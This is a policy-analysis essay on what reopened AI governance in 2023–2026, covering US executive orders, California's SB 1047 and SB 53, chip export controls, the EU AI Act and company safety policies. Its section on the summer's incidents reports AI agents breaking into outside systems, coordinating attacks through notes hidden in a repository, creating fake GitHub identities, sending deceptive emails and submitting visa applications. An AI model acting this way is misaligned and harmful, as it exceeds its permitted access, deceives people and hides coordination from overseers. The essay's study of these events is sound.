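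The Chinese company DeepSeek happened to release R1 on the day of the revocation. R1 was a cheap reasoning model that soon alarmed American investors, and a researcher who matched reopenings to model launches by date would have recorded a capability jump. But R1 fails the hoop test as a cause of the revocation, because the Republicans had promised to revoke the order long before the model came out.

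Trump's repeal abolished compulsory reporting, but his government never gave up voluntary testing. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. Trump's officials kept the NIST office that ran this testing and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. PPC Land therefore overstates how far policy moved when it calls the policy of June 2026 "a full circle".

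### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, so they could fix their software first. OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities, also to a limited group.

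Washington reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large financial firms to an urgent meeting, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. Technology companies and others in the White House objected, and the idea went no further.

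Officials drafted an order with a voluntary review instead, and the White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on planes. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", PBS reported.

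He signed a revised version on 2 June. The leaked draft makes it possible to see what the delay changed.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Set by training compute | Set by a classified test of hacking ability | Set by a classified test of hacking ability |
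| What the government gets | Security plans and test results | Up to 90 days' early access | Up to 30 days' early access |
| Licensing | Not required | Ruled out | Ruled out |

### What the June order contains

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own computers. In it, Trump gives several agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military and civilian networks. He also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

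The part on frontier models gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking and to design a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer in the scheme can ask whether its model counts, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

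The 30 days run up to the day the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Several summaries instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

This order is less likely to go out of date than Biden's. The NSA's director can change the threshold as models improve, without a new order, and the threshold depends on measuring an ability directly instead of inferring it from training compute. But the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell where it is or whether anyone has changed it.

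Officials could still revisit the order if its implementation fails. The order provides no additional funding. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) puts the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at 20 to 30, and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200 under Trump. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that developers recently released six frontier models in three months.

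### Did Mythos change the government's mind?

The strongest evidence that capability was the trigger is that Trump reopened his own policy. Some of his advisers had changed, but that can't explain much, because Sacks stopped a signing even after he had left. Officials clearly knew about Mythos before they drafted the order. The order also fits the model closely, since its threshold concerns hacking, Mythos's strength, and it does not address biological weapons, biased decisions or lost jobs. The European Commission, on a different political calendar, was seeking access to Mythos during the same weeks.

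The German Marshall Fund offers a second cause, the coming elections, in its phrase "the midterms and Mythos". Polls found that nearly twice as many voters viewed AI negatively as positively. Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged the president to make testing of advanced models compulsory. The same-government test can't rule out fear of a coming election as a cause.

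The election may have made officials keener to act on AI, but it doesn't explain why they chose to focus on hacking. Voters were complaining about data centres and jobs, and the order deals with neither, which makes it an odd thing to offer them. Trump also signed it without a livestream or a public ceremony, and the guests at the abandoned ceremony in May were to have been chief executives.

CSIS analysts accept that the order originated with Mythos, but they conclude that the model changed the administration's approach very little. The order dropped licensing and cut the review period to a third of its length in the draft, and the largest developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. On this reading, the president and the technology executives he listens to decided the policy, and Mythos only forced them to publish something.

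The leaked draft supports only part of this. The May version was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, so the late pressure from industry only caused a 12-day delay and shortened the review period by 60 days. Compulsory review was defeated earlier, in the weeks when officials were arguing over Hassett's suggestion. Industry argued against it then too, but so did people in the White House who already opposed it. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

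The two readings mostly explain different things. Capability was very probably the trigger, since it is hard to see why this government would have written an order on frontier models in the spring of 2026 without Mythos. Politics, in particular the president's dislike of regulation, explains why the order was so mild. CSIS treats politics as setting the direction of policy, but strictly speaking policy moved towards tighter oversight, and hardly anyone seems to have responded to Mythos by proposing to loosen it further.

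### Ten days later

Soon after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. On the evening of 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic replied that it couldn't separate foreigners from other users on short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

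Officials worried that users could get past the models' safety guardrails and access their full hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners.

This is evidence against the idea that the administration would only ever act lightly. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) points out that the order had disclaimed a licensing regime and argues that the government then moved to create one. The order and the letter do not conflict legally, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, while the letter relied on export control law, which already lets the Commerce Department restrict a particular item. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

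Capability explains the letter only if the term includes who can use a technology. Selected partners had been using a Mythos model since April without any such order. In June, however, the public gained access to a closely related model, and officials came to doubt the guardrails. Their doubt counts as new evidence about risk.

The government and Anthropic were also already in conflict. In late February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. That conflict could have made officials quicker to use a crude measure. Nobody can test this properly until another company releases an equally capable model and officials doubt its guardrails too.

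The framework that the June order called for was ready in early August, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents from people who knew about the talks. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a source told her that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers were to hand over models close to launch, and their own staff would have limited access during the review. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

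Opinions differ even more about this framework than about the order. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects a closed-door system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. If he is right, CSIS relied too heavily on the policy's text. But Thierer has opposed most AI regulation, and outsiders cannot easily assess a secret framework.

### The summer's incidents

In July and August several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's security researchers traced one breach, of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to early May. Agents working on an unreleased model had struggled with the security tasks in a test and began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. They came to use the notes as a kind of message board, sharing partly finished attacks and dividing up the work. In another case, an outside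 testing firm misconfigured an evaluation, which gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model found a flaw in another company's service and made unauthorised changes there.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, turned off some of their safeguards, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included setting up fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute stressed that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and shouldn't be counted as separate incidents.

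These events probably did not prompt the August framework. Officials presented it to the companies on 4 August, in the middle of the disclosures, but the June order had already set a deadline of 1 August. The meeting would almost certainly have taken place that week even if no model had misbehaved.

The White House accord of 29 September was more plausibly a response to incidents. Officials had no deadline to meet, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord also addressed whether companies can control their own models, which is where the summer's failures had occurred, whereas the June order dealt with what outsiders might do with a powerful model. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings.

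An older, weaker model wouldn't have organised weeks of joint hacking with copies of itself, so the worst incidents required a more capable one. Officials had already acted on hacking in June, but apparently not on companies' internal controls. By the earlier rule for mixed cases, the accord belongs under both causes, and the incidents determined its timing.

The administration's next step had less to do with advances in capability. After the accord, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Models could operate web browsers well before 2026, so an older model could probably have submitted the applications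 in the same poorly isolated test. By mid-October the task force had told companies to report incidents and had begun work under a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Politics again limited how far the response went. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day Trump signed the accord, he also promised never to stifle the technology and called the deal "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had previously committed to them.

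On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments, which it had agreed with the six companies:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

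Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Still, the same signatories had made their own agreement more specific after nine weeks, with no change in who controlled it. An election had taken place in between, and the first set of deadlines falls three days before a new Congress meets. The White House may have wanted something to show the incoming majority. But the end of the year is also a natural deadline, so the timing is at most weak evidence that the election mattered.

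### Congress and the midterms

Members of Congress read about the same models and break-ins but passed no law on them. By mid-September they had nearly lost the chance to act before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, had been negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On the morning of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the two had reached a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would now have to take place in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

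At about the same time, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill to make safety reviews compulsory. A Republican objection blocked it, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection is enough to stop the Senate from passing a bill quickly by unanimous consent. Two of Warner's other bills, on hospital cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, passed.

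The contrast between the White House and Congress favours the institutional view. News of Mythos and the break-ins reached both, and the president could respond by signing an order or hosting a lunch. The approaching election seems to have slowed Congress, an effect that people who expect elections to reopen settlements tend to overlook. Legislators had little time left in Washington, and a party that expects to gain seats has a reason to wait.

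In November the Democrats won control of Congress, though AI's part in their victory is uncertain. This is the first change in who controls federal AI policy since January 2025, and it is partial. Trump can veto the new Congress's bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. WilmerHale expects more oversight, which doesn't require the president's signature. For example, committees can demand the unpublished August framework and question the companies about whether they have hired their auditors.

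If Congress makes safety reviews compulsory in 2027, the election would explain only part of the change. Warner's bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led framework, both predate the election. Legislators had thus begun to reopen the voluntary approach under the old majority. A law in 2027 would resemble the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in that technical advances had started the revision before an election affected how far it went.

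### Two California bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, exactly a year later. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both, and Democrats held large majorities in the legislature throughout. The bills' requirements were very different, so signing the second was not necessarily a reversal.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
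| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of one | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off completely | No requirement |
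| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by their size and cost, because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold, so that objection can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The difference in duties is a likelier explanation. SB 1047 could have made a company liable for failing to prevent a disaster, whereas SB 53 mainly requires it to tell the public how it is handling the risk and to do what it says. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

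Newsom could have held the same opinion when he vetoed the strict bill and when he signed the mild one, SB 53, so the signing was not a reversal. He also left the matter open when he issued the veto, appointing a group of experts the same day and promising to work with legislators on a new bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and SB 53 follows much of it.

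Negotiation over what companies and the governor would accept explains the text of the second bill much better than advances in capability do, though these may have helped a little. Developers released the first strong reasoning models between the two bills, and the experts wrote that models had advanced rapidly since the veto. But more dangerous technology would normally be a reason for a stricter bill than the one Newsom had rejected, and he signed a looser one.

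Under a partial review clause in California's SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, although only the legislature can change them. Federal pressure on the law may come sooner. PPC Land's list of the Trump administration's AI measures includes an order Trump signed in December 2025 that was meant to protect AI companies from differing state laws. If the federal government overrides SB 53, the cause will be a dispute over which level of government should regulate AI.

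### AI chips

Chip export controls provide the best long series of federal decisions on AI, because officials have revised them repeatedly under presidents of both parties.

| Date | President | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Biden | Licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China | China could use them for weapons, military planning and surveillance |
| October 2023 | Biden | New performance measures, and licences for many more countries | Companies had designed chips just under the limits, and buyers could go through third countries |
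| January 2025 | Biden | Licences worldwide, with caps on sales to most countries | Smuggling, and a wish to keep the most advanced AI in trusted places |
| May 2025 | Trump | Repeal of the January rule announced | It would burden companies and offend friendly countries |
| November 2026 | Trump | Licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import |

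The 2023 change was a response to how manufacturers had got round the original rule. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing speed and one of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The new rule dropped the data limit and based the licence requirement on processing power. It also covered processing power per square millimetre, so that companies couldn't avoid the rule by selling more, smaller chips.

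No capability had advanced in this case, since the A800 was a slightly worse chip than the A100, and the same administration was still in office. The closest label is failed implementation, because companies had obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that officials would probably update the controls at least once a year.

Only the repeal of May 2025 looks like the result of a change of government. Biden's officials had issued the worldwide rule in their last week, and Trump's officials announced on 13 May that they would scrap it, two days before companies had to start complying. The government dropped the rule because the administration had changed, and did so that week because of the compliance date. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule from the start, and many of the countries facing caps disliked it, so a Democratic successor might also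 have softened it, but is less likely to have abandoned it altogether.

Trump's officials then revised their own policy several times. In April 2025 they required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China within Biden's limits, and by August they had made the revenue-sharing deal that allowed its sale. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 on similar terms. Both concessions followed heavy lobbying by Nvidia and trade negotiations with Beijing. The rule of November 2026 tightened controls. The party in power therefore predicts very little about whether chip controls get tighter or looser.

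Better technology also does not predict whether export controls will loosen or tighten. In the 1990s, officials raised the limits on computer exports as computers improved, because they thought it pointless to withhold what buyers could get elsewhere. Biden's officials instead wanted to keep as large a lead as possible, so they did not raise the limit on chip exports as chips got faster.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to GPUs (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) closes a gap that officials had known about for years. The House passed a bill on remote access in September 2024, so the gap alone can't explain why the administration acted when it did. The administration may have acted because rented chips looked more dangerous as Chinese models kept coming close to the American frontier, a trend Nolan observed in August. The midterms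 are a poor explanation, because the rule took effect 16 days after the vote, before the new Congress met.

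## The EU AI Act and company safety policies: revision with little or no turnover

In the United States, a change of president interrupts almost any long series of decisions on AI. The European Union is a useful comparison because Ursula von der Leyen has been president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, since December 2019 and kept the job after the 2024 elections. AI companies are useful to compare too, because they don't hold elections. So when the Commission or a company revises its rules on AI, a new leader usually can't be the reason.

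Von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president, but there was some turnover elsewhere. The European Parliament moved to the right in 2024, and EU laws need its approval as well as that of the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote. Most of von der Leyen's commissioners were also new that December, including Henna Virkkunen, who took over digital policy.

### ChatGPT and the AI Act

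The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its requirements on how an AI system is used. Software that screens job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. The drafters assumed that regulators could judge a system's risk from its purpose. That assumption doesn't hold for a general-purpose model, because companies can build thousands of products on it, each with different risks.

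The usual story is that ChatGPT exposed this gap when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. They describe the Parliament's text of June 2023 as the first draft to take full account of the new models. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls the story incomplete and lists several earlier steps:

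- In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group he works for, and others warned in a public consultation that the proposal had no answer to general-purpose AI.
- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, suggested that such AI might need its own treatment.
- In 2022 France took the chair and proposed to treat these models separately from other AI systems.
- In late 2022 the member states agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties.

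Uuk has an interest in this account, since his organisation gave one of the warnings and he helped shape the provisions. But the Council's drafts carry dates, and the French one came out months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot be the reason legislators first took up general-purpose AI.

Capability change could still be the reason. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020, so specialists could already see in 2021 that one model might do many jobs, and they based their warning on that.

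ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public and to the attention of more politicians. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The Council's version of the Act had left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later, but the Parliament's version of June 2023 set out tiered duties. Under the final deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with lighter duties for most open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose models, but with weaker and vaguer duties.

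Capability did not push every government the same way, however. In autumn 2023 several member states, including France, Germany and Italy, resisted the Parliament's approach, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December only after a 36-hour session. France had promoted separate rules for these models the year before, under the same president. In between, a group of researchers had founded Mistral, a Paris company that builds general-purpose models, which gave the French government a national champion to protect. (The country chairing the Council is supposed to broker agreement, so its 2022 proposal may not have reflected what France itself wanted.)

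All of this happened before the Act became law in 2024, so it doesn't count as a reopening. In the best-known example of technology overtaking an AI law, legislators were changing a bill, which is much easier than changing a law because the text is already under negotiation and no company has spent money complying with it. If the Act had passed in early 2022, the same changes would have needed a new proposal from the Commission and a new agreement between the Parliament and the Council.

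### Changing the details without a new law

After seeing their draft go out of date, the legislators let officials change some of the details. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries *systemic risk*, which brings stricter duties. The Commission can change this threshold through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold.

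The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are comparable, for example after an alert from the panel of 60 independent experts that Uuk describes. A developer above the limit can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify. These exceptions matter because, at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a capability that took 10^25 operations at the time of the deal would take about 5 × 10^22 three years later. California's officials, by comparison, can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

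The Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, but legislators left the methods to a Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act until formal technical standards exist. More than twenty companies had signed by July 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

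Uuk values the Code as a way of updating expectations "without reopening the law". That works for companies that sign. Meta, which hasn't signed, must still obey the Act, but an improved Code won't apply to it, and a much tougher version might lead other companies to withdraw. The Commission's position has been somewhat stronger since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, test models, order them off the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

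### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission reopened the Act itself despite these devices. On 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force, the Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council adopted the changes in June 2026, weeks before the largest group of duties was due to begin.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
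| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |

Late technical standards are the most direct explanation for the delay. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn such requirements into instructions engineers could follow. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but by that autumn the bodies expected to finish many of them only towards the end of 2026, after the duties were due to start.

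Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. In June 2025, five months before the proposal, Virkkunen said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready, and a reason given in advance is harder to dismiss as an excuse. The Commission's draft also tied the start of the duties to the arrival of standards and guidance, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That link would have been unnecessary if the aim had simply been less regulation. The Parliament and the Council later replaced it with fixed dates.

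But late standards explain only part of the package. The Commission also proposed to extend relief for small companies to medium-sized ones, and to drop companies' duty to ensure their staff understood AI. Neither change depended on a missing standard. Both fit the drive for competitiveness that followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, who blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over European digital rules during those months.

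The Parliament elected in 2024 had less influence than its shift to the right might suggest. The Commission refused a delay in July 2025 and proposed one that November, with no EU election in between. When the Parliament voted on its version in March 2026, most of the centre-left supported the delay, so the delay didn't depend on the new right-wing members. Their votes can be decisive, as they were in November 2025, when the centre-right relied on the far right to pass cuts to companies' environmental reporting duties. The new Parliament may also have encouraged the Commission to propose more than it otherwise would have, which wouldn't show in the vote.

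Advances in capability had little to do with the delay. If better models had caused it, we would expect the Omnibus to change the rules on those models, but it left the start dates of those rules alone. The postponed rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where software raised the same concerns before ChatGPT. Rapid progress may have made the standards harder to write, but standards committees are slow on most subjects.

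During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and here capability played a clearer part. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced such images in large numbers around the turn of the year. The change belongs under both capability and incidents, because image editing had become easily available to millions of people on a social network and the resulting scandal prompted the ban. The legislators loosened one part of the Act and tightened another in a single amendment, for unrelated reasons, so recording the Omnibus as one reopening with one cause would miss the difference between the two changes.

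### From a delay to a call for pacing

In November 2025 von der Leyen's Commission proposed delaying much of the EU AI Act. In her State of the Union address in September 2026, she called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

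The two positions are compatible, since one concerns how companies use AI in areas such as hiring and the other concerns how fast developers build the most powerful models. They show that one leader can want looser rules for some AI and greater caution about the rest. Her speech came days after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown and said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. She may have been reacting to the same progress, to Amodei's argument or to the summer's break-ins, and the timing fits all three.

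Enforcement followed the speech, which did not itself reopen the Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases have raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

Gstrein and colleagues explain that the Act focuses on systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, and excludes those intended purely for research and development. The original proposal assumed that a model still in the laboratory could hardly hurt anyone outside, which was reasonable in 2021. But some of the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were running on unreleased models. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a model's life cycle as starting with its main training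 run, but that may not help with a model that never goes on sale.

If the Commission decides that it lacks the power to act and proposes an amendment, the proposal will be a strong European example of advances in capability reopening an AI law, under the same Commission president who proposed the original. The incidents that revealed the gap in its powers will also have contributed.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

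Companies can change their safety policies without a parliament's approval, and they do so often. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, promising stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help with, for example, making biological weapons. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

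Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most revisions were small, and the company had always intended the policy to be a living document. Anthropic therefore didn't break a promise merely by revising the text, but it could still do so by removing a commitment.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024 mainly because of its experience running it. The revision replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks and that quarterly deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also admitted in its public log of updates that it had finished its latest evaluations three days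 late, and that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the dangers at this level would come mostly from many users getting round a model's protections, and that few employees could steal a model. The explanation may be right, but the company eased the standard only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had to meet that standard.

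The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic split its safety policy into plans it would carry out whatever its rivals did and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement.

The thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy had proved ambiguous. Claude models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

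Governments had also not acted as Anthropic had hoped, which the company attributed partly to an "anti-regulatory political climate". Some of the strictest safeguards seemed out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible.

In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it was giving up its unconditional promise because of a situation it expected.

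Advances in capability best explain why the rewrite came in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Competition and politics better explain the direction of the changes, because stronger models alone would have justified stronger safeguards.

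The political reason also connects the rewrite to a change of government, although Anthropic's top leadership had not changed. The company did not blame the 2024 US election, but the federal government had become much less interested in AI safety rules after Trump returned to office. An election can therefore help reopen a private company's policy.

Anthropic concluded from its experience that government engagement on safety was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable", which counts against the capability view. Less than four months later, Trump signed his order on frontier models in response to Mythos, so the remark was soon out of date, at least on hacking.

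*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously welcomes the rewrite. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### A threshold that the company reached

The later revisions in 2026 mostly concerned definitions, and the threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to define. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress at least doubles for reasons that probably include automation. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such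 years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In April Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in its researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed badly without help from AI. Both clarifications are defensible, and the second also ruled out one way the company might have crossed the threshold.

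An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

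Anthropic did not rewrite the policy in response, and the July version was still current on 2 December, according to its website. A conditional policy lets a company change what it does as capabilities advance without reopening the text. But the February rewrite had changed what meeting the threshold required. Anthropic now had to do extra security work and produce a risk report with outside review, and it had no unconditional duty to stop.

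Even so, Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

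Competition had not eased since February. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he considered a six-week delay a large concession. He had cited rivals as a reason to drop an unconditional promise, yet nine months later he accepted a delay that they had not matched. Competition alone can't explain both decisions. Faster progress could well explain the change, although the midterms had also made new regulation more likely.

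### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes the framework as limiting development and deployment according to a model's level of risk. OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk after safeguards.

OpenAI replaced this text on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had dropped the old limit and would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gave advances in capability as the background to the change,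 since safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved.

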